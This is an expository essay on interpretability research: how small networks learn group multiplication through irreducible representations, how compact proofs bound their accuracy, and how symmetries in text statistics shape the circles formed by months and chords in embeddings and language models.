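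Neither observation implies the other. The trace of the standard irrep uses one irrep, but it peaks at a single permutation and so is not constant on cosets. Most lists that are constant on cosets mix several irreps. Wu and colleagues prove that a list with both properties must have the form $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$. For a single input list, the new account therefore only combines the two old ones. It adds a description of how the lists fit together: all neurons in a circuit share the vector $a$, every pair from $B$ has a neuron, and the input weights determine the output weights.

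It also makes a finer prediction about wrong answers. If $z$ differs from the correct answer by one swap, the standard irrep's trace is 2 whichever objects are swapped, but the score in the example above ranges from 0 to 6 depending on the swap. This could explain some of the variance that traces left unexplained.

The account also helps explain why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 training runs on $S_5$ learned the standard irrep much more often than the other four-dimensional one, the sign-standard irrep. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to choose between the two at random because they have the same dimension. The sign-standard irrep multiplies the standard matrix of every odd permutation by −1, so swapping objects 1 and 2 takes $b_1$ to $-b_2$, and a $\rho$-set has to contain the negatives as well. It therefore has ten vectors instead of five, and the circuit needs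 $10^2 = 100$ neurons instead of $5^2 = 25$.

| Irrep of $S_5$ | Dimension | Smallest $\rho$-set | Neurons for a full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that the order of this table matches how often networks learn each irrep. This fits well at the two ends, since the standard irrep is common and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The match is weaker for the three irreps in between, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as about equally frequent. If the 50 networks had 128 neurons like the main one, those that learned the second five-dimensional irrep also had too few neurons for a full circuit, so they must have used something other than a full circuit.

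Of the 100 $S_5$ networks that Wu and colleagues trained, 45 departed from the account, either because $a$ varied between neurons or because some pairs had no neuron. The networks with a varying $a$ had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. For $A_5$, 78% of networks departed from the account. The account also does not describe modular addition, where networks spread their phases around the circle and need a single sum over neurons instead of a sum over pairs. Cosets do not help explain modular addition either when $n$ is prime, because the only subgroups of $C_n$ are then the trivial group and $C_n$ itself.

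### Why training finds irreps

None of these explanations covers why gradient descent arrives at irreps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that it almost always does under some simplifying assumptions. They extend an analysis of cyclic groups from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

Any list $\nu$ of one number per group element splits into parts that belong to the different irreps. The part for $\rho$ is a matrix $\hat\nu[\rho]$, which generalises the Fourier coefficient of a wave. He and colleagues show that training changes each neuron so as to increase

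$$\Omega = \sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat u[\rho]^{*}\,\hat r[\rho]\,\hat l[\rho]\big),$$

where $\rho$ runs over the non-trivial irreps, $d_\rho$ is the dimension of $\rho$, and the star means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. No term mixes two irreps. They compete only because the training procedure keeps the length of each list fixed, so one part can grow only at the expense of the others.

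The competition is easiest to follow in a commutative group, where the matrices are single numbers. If the three parts for $\rho$ all have size $s_\rho$ and their phases are aligned, then

$$\frac{ds_\rho}{dt} = A\,s_\rho^2 - D(t)\,s_\rho ,$$

where $A$ is a constant and $D(t)$ is the same for every irrep. The relative growth rate is $A s_\rho - D(t)$, so whichever irrep starts out largest grows fastest and pulls further ahead. The random starting weights decide the winner.

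The theorem shows that, for any finite group, each neuron ends up with one irrep, or with a complex irrep and its conjugate. The surviving matrices have rank one, so each is a column times a row, and the output matrix is proportional to the product $\hat r[\rho]\,\hat l[\rho]$. These forms match those that Wu and colleagues had measured in individual neurons. The theorem covers only the part of the $\rho$-set account that concerns single neurons. It does not establish that the vectors belong to a finite set or that neurons share the vector $a$.

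The theorem assumes that the network squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. It also assumes training on the whole multiplication table, so it cannot explain grokking or generalisation to unseen pairs. The loss is an approximation that is valid while the scores are small, and a second stage of training then scales them up. He and colleagues prove that the finished network is accurate only for commutative groups without non-trivial real irreps, such as $C_n$ with odd $n$, and for a version in which both inputs share one list. In that case the score, up to a constant and a scale, is 2 for the correct answer $xy$ and 1 for each of $xx$ and $yy$. For 3 and 4 in $C_5$, the correct answer, 2, scores higher than the false peaks at 1 and 3.

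Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that multiply $k$ elements in a row, starting from weights close to zero. Neurons stay nearly inactive for a long time and then grow abruptly, and the network learns one irrep after another. When the inputs are plain labels, the next irrep is the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{(m_\rho\,d_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

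where $m_\rho$ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for complex ones. For two elements of $S_5$, this is 1 for the sign irrep and 0.5 for the four-dimensional ones. For five elements it is 1 and 0.0625. Marchetti and colleagues think the small difference at $k=2$ is the reason Chughtai and colleagues saw only a loose tendency to learn low-dimensional irreps first.

He and colleagues found the opposite bias in their experiments, with more neurons settling on higher-dimensional irreps. Random starting weights have more of their length in those irreps, which gives those irreps an early advantage. The two results need not conflict, because one concerns the order in which a network learns irreps and the other concerns the share of neurons each irrep gets. But both theories treat the two four-dimensional irreps of $S_5$ alike, so neither explains why networks prefer the standard one. The best explanation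 for that preference is still the count of 25 neurons against 100.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory of modular addition starts by decomposing the weights into Fourier modes, and so assumes the basis it should explain. The paper instead looks for statistics of the training data that make the early gradients favour those modes. The earlier theorems still hold, since any list of numbers can be rewritten in the Fourier basis, but the objection matters for tasks where nobody knows in advance which basis to try.

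### When the symmetry is not the task

The two-sided equivariance of the $\rho$-set circuit is an unusually strong constraint because all inputs lie in one orbit. Multiplying $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right can turn any of the 14,400 input pairs $(x, y)$ into any other. A full table of scores for $S_5$ has $120^3 = 1{,}728{,}000$ entries, but equivariance leaves only 120 of them free, one for each value of $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. If the largest of these is the one for the identity, the network gives the correct product for every pair.

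For group multiplication, an analyst who knows how a circuit's scores transform knows almost everything about what it computes. Symmetry reveals much less about an image classifier, because equivariance under quarter-turns only relates its outputs on at most four versions of the same photograph.

The analysts also had a complete list of candidate explanations, which does not exist for most features of a language or vision model. They could test every neuron against every irrep and every subgroup, on every possible input. Stander and colleagues name several of these advantages but still found the work difficult, and their conclusions differed from those Chughtai and colleagues drew from the same kind of network.

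Many tasks involve steps that cannot be undone, such as resetting a counter, so they do not form a group. For this reason, Marchetti and colleagues describe groups as only a small part of algebraic computation. Fourier features appear in language models that do arithmetic, and months of the year can form a circle in a model's activations, but a cyclic group describes only a little of what such a model has learned about numbers or months.

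## Turning a symmetry explanation into a proof of accuracy

A complete $\rho$-set circuit for the standard irrep provably multiplies elements of $S_5$ correctly if the coordinates of $a$ are all different. Whether a given trained network contains such a circuit is an empirical question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws this distinction for irrep-based algorithms in general. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues does not answer the question, because it concerns a simplified training procedure and not any particular set of weights. Trained weights never match a formula exactly, so an analyst needs a way to decide how close the match must be.

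*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a demanding standard, in which the analyst uses an explanation of the network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The explanation is good if the bound is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

### What counts as a compact proof

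The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and covers all networks of the same design, so the length of the proof is essentially the program's running time. Time spent studying the network beforehand does not count toward this length.

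Two trivial programs show the extremes of the trade-off between running time and the tightness of the bound. One always outputs 0, which takes no time but gives a vacuous bound. The other tries every input, which takes the most time but gives the exact accuracy. Trying half of the inputs can prove an accuracy of at most 50%. An explanation is useful only if it proves a tighter bound than trying inputs one by one would in the same time.

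Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it. With part of this explanation, one can prove that checking inputs with at most three distinct numbers is enough. A shorter proof also groups all numbers well below the largest.

| Proof | Operations | Mean proven accuracy |
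|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The bounds fall because the proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained parts of a network with whatever values would reduce accuracy most, whereas ordinary ablation uses zeros or random values.

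### The verifier for group multiplication

Wu and colleagues applied this standard to their $\rho$-set explanation. Their program, the verifier, receives the weights, the group and a written-out explanation that gives each neuron an irrep and the vectors $a$, $b$ and $b'$. A false explanation can lower the bound but can never push it above the true accuracy. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the $\rho$-set formulas exactly.
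2. Find its margin $M$, the smallest amount by which the correct answer outscores any other.
3. For each input pair, find an upper bound $L(x,y)$ on how much the real network's scores could eat into that margin.
4. Output the fraction of pairs for which $M > L(x,y)$.

To see why this works, let $f$ be the real network's score and $\tilde f$ the idealised one, both for the same $x$ and $y$. For any wrong answer $z$,

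$$f(xy) - f(z) = \big[\tilde f(xy) - \tilde f(z)\big] - \big[\tilde f(xy) - f(xy)\big] - \big[f(z) - \tilde f(z)\big].$$

The first bracket is at least $M$, and the other two add up to at most $L$. If $M$ is larger than $L$, the real network must give the correct answer.

In the 25-neuron example from the previous section, the correct answer scored 8 and the nearest wrong answers scored 6, so $M = 2$. If the verifier can show that, for a given pair, every real score is within 0.9 of the ideal one, then $L$ is at most 1.8 and the pair counts. If it can only show that the scores are within 1.1, $L$ could be 2.2 and the pair does not count, even though the network may well get it right.

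### Where the symmetry saves work

For one input pair, a network with $m$ hidden neurons needs about $m|G|$ multiplications to score all $|G|$ answers. With 128 neurons and the 120 elements of $S_5$, that is 15,360. Trying all 14,400 pairs takes about 221 million multiplications, or $O(m|G|^3)$ in general. Steps 2 and 3 would take as much computation if the verifier carried them out directly.

Symmetry means step 2 takes very little compute. The idealised score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so every input pair produces the same 120 scores in a different order, and so the same margin. The verifier runs the idealised network once, with the identity as both inputs, to get the margin for all 14,400 pairs.

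The verifier must first confirm that the symmetry holds by checking that the matrices $\rho(g)$ permute the listed vectors, that all neurons in a circuit share the same $a$, and that the pairs of vectors have equal weight. For the standard irrep, checking the permutations takes roughly $120 \times 25 \times 16 = 48{,}000$ operations.

Step 3 cannot use the same shortcut because the real network is only approximately symmetric. The verifier has to visit every input pair, but it can avoid looping over the answers. Let $h$ be the list of hidden activations for one pair, $u(z)$ the list of output weights for answer $z$, and $\beta(z)$ the bias, with tildes for the idealised versions. Then

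$$f(z) - \tilde f(z) = \big(u(z) - \tilde u(z)\big)\cdot h \;+\; \tilde u(z)\cdot(h - \tilde h) \;+\; \beta(z) - \tilde\beta(z).$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$|f(z) - \tilde f(z)| \;\le\; \max_z \|u(z) - \tilde u(z)\|\,\|h\| \;+\; \max_z\|\tilde u(z)\|\,\|h - \tilde h\| \;+\; \max_z|\beta(z) - \tilde\beta(z)| .$$

The three maxima are the same for every input, so the verifier computes them once. Each pair then takes $O(m)$ operations, so the whole verifier takes $O(m|G|^2)$, a factor of $|G|$ fewer than brute force.

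Nearly all of the work now goes into the comparison with the real network. Gross, who also worked on the group networks, said in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), that essentially all of the proof deals with such error terms. The inequality behind them does not involve groups and would apply to any two networks of this shape.

The measured saving is also much smaller than a factor of 120, since the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds. I suspect that fixed overheads matter at this size and that brute force benefits from fast matrix multiplication, in which case the gap should widen for larger groups. The 0.75 seconds exclude the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues automated this search, but its clustering step was fragile, so they ran it several times per network and kept the explanation with the best bound. Choosing the best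 one is legitimate because the bound is valid for any explanation. Someone who only wants to know the accuracy of these networks is better off trying all the inputs.

### Results on 100 networks

Brute force gave a mean accuracy of 100% for the 100 networks trained on $S_5$, and the mean bound from the $\rho$-set explanation was 50.4%. Few networks had bounds near that mean. About half had bounds close to 100%, including 45 with bounds of at least 95%, and most of the rest had bounds of 0%.

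For the 55 networks whose weights fit the explanation, the mean bound was 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 networks must have contributed almost nothing to the overall mean. This split is partly a result of the method, because the verifier relies on the same properties that those 45 networks lack. The 91.7% is better evidence for the explanation, because networks with the right structure could still have been too noisy for the margin to exceed the error, and most were not.

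The coset explanation gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues built the idealised network for this explanation by averaging each neuron's input weights over the relevant cosets. That network's margins were above zero, but the error bounds were far larger than the margins. The coset explanation leaves the output weights mostly unspecified and doesn't cover the bias, so the verifier had to assume the worst case for both. Training networks without a bias did not help.

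The $\rho$-set explanation also gave useful bounds for some networks trained on $S_4$ and $A_5$. However, 48% of the $S_4$ networks departed from it, and $A_5$ networks did so even more often.

### What a failed proof means

The 45 unexplained $S_5$ networks had either a varying $a$ or missing pairs $(b,b')$, and the derivation of the symmetry fails in both cases. Substituting $c$ and $c'$ for $b$ and $b'$ removes $x$ and $y$ from the ReLU only if $a$ is the same for every pair. The substitution also reorders the pairs, so if some pairs have no neuron, different terms are missing for different inputs and the sum no longer stays the same.

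Wu and colleagues found these departures when they tried to prove bounds and failed. All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions, with neurons that use a single irrep and are constant on cosets, so an analyst who checked only these properties would have considered every network explained. The failed proofs also suggest what to study next. In the networks with a varying $a$, the vectors all lie in a two-dimensional subspace, which nobody has explained. For the networks with missing pairs, Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

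An explanation can still be right when the bound is 0%, because the inequalities may be too loose or the clustering may have picked the wrong vectors. Wu and colleagues concede that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary.

Their attempt to bound the loss instead of the accuracy shows how much depends on the inequalities. If the correct answer provably leads each of the other 119 by at least $d$, then the cross-entropy loss on that input is at most

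$$\log\!\big(1 + 119\,e^{-d}\big).$$

A lead of $d = 2$ guarantees the right answer but only limits the loss to at most 2.84, compared with 4.79 for a network that scores all answers equally. Trained networks can have losses around $10^{-6}$. The bound is loose because it assumes that each of the 119 wrong answers scores only $d$ below the right one. Neither this method nor a second one gave meaningful bounds on the loss, even with the same networks and explanation as before.

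### Proofs and causal interventions

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions, in which they altered parts of the network and checked whether its performance changed as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained on $C_{53}$, to which the coset account cannot apply because 53 is prime. Each column gives the mean accuracy over 128 networks.

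| Intervention | $S_5$ | $C_{53}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add random noise to the activations | 97.8% | 76.90% |

All the effects go in the same direction. The absolute-value result has a more general explanation, so it doesn't specifically support the coset account, in which a neuron matters whenever its input is not zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$ and the vectors in $B$ sum to zero, the contributions from $t/2$ cancel in the $\rho$-set circuit, leaving only those from $|t|/2$. Replacing ReLU with $|t|$ therefore doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate.

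These interventions could have produced strong evidence against the coset account, but passing them is only weak support for it. With compact proofs, roughly the reverse is true. A tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong support for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is weak evidence against it. An analyst can reasonably use both methods.

Interventions also don't measure how simple an explanation is. Gross makes this point about causal scrubbing, a method that randomises everything that is irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. An explanation that consisted of the whole network would pass this test perfectly, but a compact proof based on it would have no advantage over brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also says that compact proofs assess accuracy and simplicity together.

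Probes are another way to compare the two older accounts. The forum post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* reports training transformers on two groups of 104 elements, one dihedral and one of a related kind called dicyclic. A probe could often read from the activations which coset the product belonged to, but on average it did no better than a reference built from the irreps the network used. This is decent evidence against a separate coset mechanism, but it is only correlational, as the author says of the measurements on the trained weights, because a network need not use everything a probe can read. A proof would be stronger, but Wu and colleagues have only preliminary observations for groups like this dicyclic one, which has 13 two-dimensional irreps that cannot be written with real 2×2 matrices.

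### Approximate symmetries and inputs without a group

The verifier already allows for approximate symmetry in one sense, because no trained network is exactly equivariant and $L$ measures the effect of the difference. This works well for one hidden layer, but in deeper networks the worst-case errors multiply. If a layer can increase the distance between two activation vectors by a factor of up to $K$, it can turn an error of $\varepsilon$ into one of up to $K\varepsilon$, plus any new error the layer adds. With $K = 3$, ten layers could magnify the first error 59,049 times. The actual errors may mostly cancel, but the proof has to establish this.

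Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer transformers, where the attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. Approximating the product by a column times a row causes little error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately takes less compute, but the worst-case error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

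Modular addition has a different kind of symmetry, which is only approximate. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises an earlier analysis for trying every input to the hidden layer, which compresses nothing. The paper instead treats the sum over neurons as a numerical integral around a circle of phases. Shifting every phase by the same amount doesn't change an exact integral, so changing the answer $z$ is equivalent to shifting the neurons, and one calculation covers all answers. The symmetry is approximate because a real network has finitely many neurons, which sample the circle only at certain points. Computing the bounds takes time linear in the size of the network, but Gross told Filan that they are not very tight. He thinks this is because nobody knows why the phases learned in training approximate the integral as well as they do.

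The number of orbits is a more basic limit, because a proof has to check one input from each orbit even if the network is exactly equivariant. Group multiplication has a single orbit, but quarter-turns put at most four photographs in each orbit, so a proof would still have to check at least a quarter of the images.

Proofs can be compact even without much symmetry. In the largest-of-four task, the inputs do not form a group, and the only obvious symmetry is that reordering the numbers doesn't change the answer. The networks nearly ignore the order of the first three numbers. The proof uses this by assuming the worst order, which saves a factor of six at most. The total saving was a factor of about four million, and most of it came from understanding how attention works.

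Gross therefore uses "symmetry" more broadly, to mean any difference between inputs that a network ignores. A language model probably treats synonyms, or a word with and without a capital letter, almost alike, so a proof could merge those cases. But each merger needs its own error bound, because no symmetry group guarantees that the model treats the two cases identically. Gross expects simple mergers like these to be possible in large models, but thinks most explanations more elaborate than this would make the bound vacuous.

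Someone also has to write a new proof for every task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate this for language models, using a crosscoder trained on many layers at once. The proof assumes that a single feature dominates each neuron on each input and counts all the others as error. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Penalising input from the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model.

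This method divides the work by feature and does not use a group. In early 2025, Gross hoped that studying how features interact would lead to an automated, symmetry-based way to simplify the nonlinear layers, which he considers the hardest part to compress. He did not expect proofs about large deployed models unless developers train those models to make proofs easier.

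## Months, chords and stars in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the twelve months arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, even though nothing in a language model's architecture marks the months as a cycle. They found the days of the week arranged around another circle.

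Engels and colleagues found the circles without using the calendar's symmetry. An SAE covers a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and plotted what each group contributed to the activations. They also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how poorly each group's points split into two independent coordinates or into features that never occur together. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The score narrowed the search, but the researchers had already recognised these groups by eye.

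*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circles by a symmetry of the training text. People write about January and February together roughly as often as about November and December. If how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, the circle follows from a short calculation.

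### From word counts to circles

The calculation concerns word embeddings, a simpler technology than language models, in which each word has one fixed vector. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other in a text, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. Karkada and colleagues measure how far a pair departs from chance by

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

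This is 0 for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as that. Embedding methods such as word2vec approximately find the vectors whose inner products best reproduce $M$. Each coordinate of a word's optimal vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector of $M$, multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

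If the months are numbered 0 to 11 and $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$, where $C$ depends only on the interval between months, counted around the year in either direction, then shifting every month by one place leaves $M$ unchanged. $M$ therefore satisfies the same condition as the weight matrices of equivariant layers, $WP = PW$, with word counts in place of weights, so it is also a circulant matrix.

To find its eigenvectors, try a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year, $v_j = \cos(30°kj)$. Writing $j = i + d$,

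$$\sum_j C(i-j)\,v_j = \cos(30°ki)\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos(30°kd) \;-\; \sin(30°ki)\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\sin(30°kd).$$

The last sum is zero because an interval of $d$ months forwards has the same value as one of $d$ months backwards. So the wave is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos(30°kd).$$

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. For $k$ from 1 to 5, each pair therefore gives month $m$ the coordinates

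$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\;\big(\cos(30°km),\; \sin(30°km)\big),$$

where the 6 comes from scaling the waves to unit length. These points lie on a circle. Its radius depends on the text, but its shape does not.

For example, suppose the association between two months halves with each month of separation. April is three months after January but also nine months before the next January, so the kernel sums over all such separations, $C(d) = \sum_n (1/2)^{|d+12n|}$. Summing the geometric series gives $\lambda_k = 0.75/(1.25 - \cos(30°k))$.

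| Cycles per year, $k$ | Turn per month | Eigenvalue | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 120° | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 150° | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Two waves are missing from the table. The constant wave is the same for every month, so subtracting the average removes it. The wave with $k=6$ alternates in sign and has no sine partner, so it gives a single coordinate of size 0.17.

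The first circle arranges the months in calendar order. It has the largest radius, so it fills the top two principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In this example it accounts for only 43% of the variance between months, but the share would be 59% if the association fell by 20% per month instead of 50%. Adding one axis of the second circle as a third dimension bends the calendar circle up twice and down twice per lap. This produces the saddle shape, like a Pringle crisp, that researchers had noticed in three-dimensional plots of the months.

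### Why years ripple

Years do not wrap round, so their matrix is not circulant. Place them on a line from −1 to 1 and let the association between years at $x$ and $y$ be $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$, where a larger $\sigma$ means that it fades more slowly. For closely spaced years, an eigenvector becomes a function $\varphi$ with

$$\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\varphi(y)\,dy = \lambda\,\varphi(x).$$

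Differentiating twice gives $\varphi'' = -k^2\varphi$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2} .$$

The solutions are still waves, but the two ends of the line determine which values of $k$ are possible. With $\sigma = 1$, Karkada and colleagues' formulas give about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles across the whole period for the first three waves. No two waves share a frequency, so no pair forms a circle. The first mostly climbs from the earliest year to the latest and the second rises and falls once, so plotting one against the other traces an open arch. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and bend the arch slightly in further dimensions. These bends are the ripples that researchers had already seen in language models' activations for calendar years and other sequences.

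The same waves explain why a linear probe can read a year from only a few principal components. The probe adds waves together to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. In theory, its squared error with $r$ components falls in proportion to $1/r$. For places on a two-dimensional map, the squared error falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt r$.

### How well the prediction fits

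Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and fitted the exponential kernel to the counts. They then compared the predicted curves with the embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The shapes agree closely for both months and years, though the comparison is largely visual. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that the simplest version of the theory assumes $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, while the real $M$ has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

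Some deviations from the expected shapes have recognisable causes. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when choosing the axes. In Gemma, "May" was in its proper place when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't follow the same pattern as the rest. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because they share most of their digits, even though they are a century apart.

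Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the predicted geometry of the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Using one value for each interval between months explained 87% of the variance in their co-occurrences. The first four principal components of the embeddings matched the predicted circles for $k=1$ and $k=2$ with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. The median step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, against predictions of 30° and 60°.

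A symmetry in the text does not always produce a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages. With 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they accompany. If a passage contains "December", the overlap between the two words' vectors helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved to directions at right angles to one another and the circle vanished, although the text was the same. With enough dimensions, storing related words close together no longer helped this network reconstruct them.

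### Erasing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months appear with one another, erasing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. They actually set the month-month entries of $M$ to zero, as though months appeared together only by chance, and left the text unchanged. Deleting the sentences would have been a somewhat different test, since it would also change how often "December" appears near "snow".

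In 1,000-dimensional embeddings of the 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the entries that the researchers had erased.

Karkada and colleagues attribute this to other seasonal words. In their model, the time of year $t$ is a hidden variable that affects many words. Each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$ and appears with probability

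$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big],$$

where $g$ is a symmetric bump that averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big],$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over all times $u$. The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the time between their seasons. The symmetry that the first calculation assumed follows from the model, and it covers "ski" and "beach" as well as the months.

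A rough calculation shows why erasing the months' entries has so little effect. Suppose 600 seasonal words, including the months, are spread evenly over the year, and each entry of $M$ is $c\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, where $\theta_i$ is the word's season as an angle. The yearly waves then have eigenvalue $600c/2 = 300c$, while the largest eigenvalue of the erased 12×12 block is $12c/2 = 6c$. A month's position on the circle is a weighted sum over its associations with all 600 words, and erasing the block removes 12 of those terms, so to a first approximation the months' circle shrinks by 2% and keeps its shape.

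This protection depends on compression. Embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the erased zeros along with everything else. With fewer dimensions, they keep only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, including the seasons.

As the account also predicts, embeddings built from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words recovered the circle, with the month-month entries still at zero. When the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the embeddings did not put the months in order. As Karkada and colleagues added strongly seasonal words, the error in the months' positions fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. Adding random words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

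All of this concerns word embeddings. A more direct test for a language model would be to train one on text in which the months do not co-occur, but that would take far more compute than editing a matrix.

### Major and minor chords

Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other groups. Suppose a family has one word for each group element and the entry of $M$ for words $g$ and $h$ depends only on $g^{-1}h$. Then every coordinate of word $g$ is proportional to an entry of one of the irrep matrices $\rho(g)$. The text determines how large each coordinate is, and therefore which irreps remain when the embedding has few dimensions. For $C_{12}$, this reproduces the circles of the months.

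Their new example comes from music. A major chord such as C–E–G has three notes, with steps of four and then three semitones. There are 12 major chords, one for each starting note. Transposition moves all three notes of a chord by the same number of semitones. Reflection reverses the direction of the steps, so going down four and then three semitones from C gives C–A♭–F, which is F minor. Transpositions and reflections together form a dihedral group of 24 elements, and for any two major or minor chords, exactly one element takes the first to the second.

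The corpus was 371 Bach chorales, containing about 24,000 chords. To test the symmetry, Storan and colleagues replaced each entry of $M$ with the average of all entries that would be equal under the symmetry, and measured how much variance remained.

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100% |
| Transposition only | 26 | 83.0% |
| Transposition and reflection | 19 | 82.2% |

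Transposition alone leaves 7 numbers for pairs of major chords, 7 for pairs of minor chords and 12 for mixed pairs. Reflection makes the major and minor sets equal, which removes 7 numbers and lowers the fit by less than one percentage point. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82.2%. The 19-number model also predicted held-out chorales about as well as the larger models did, and it needed the fewest chorales to do so. This held-out test is better evidence for the reflection symmetry than the table, because it penalises overfitting.

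The main plane of the embeddings belongs to an irrep in which each semitone turns the chord by 150°. A fifth, the interval from C to G, is seven semitones, so it turns the chord by $7 \times 150° = 1050°$, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the major chords lie in the order of the circle of fifths. The minor chords form a second circle of equal size in the same plane, offset by an angle that depends on the music. The 24 predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For the next two planes, the similarity was 0.94 and 0.80.

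The 0.98 is not fully independent of the 82.2%, because the positions follow by algebra once the counts have the symmetry. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a more interesting case because the theorem does not cover it. The same two circles appeared in its third layer, with a similarity of 0.91 to the prediction. But Storan and colleagues calculated this prediction from inner products of ChordBERT's own activations, not from Bach's chord counts. The result shows that the activations have the dihedral structure, but not that the music's statistics produced it.

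### The night sky

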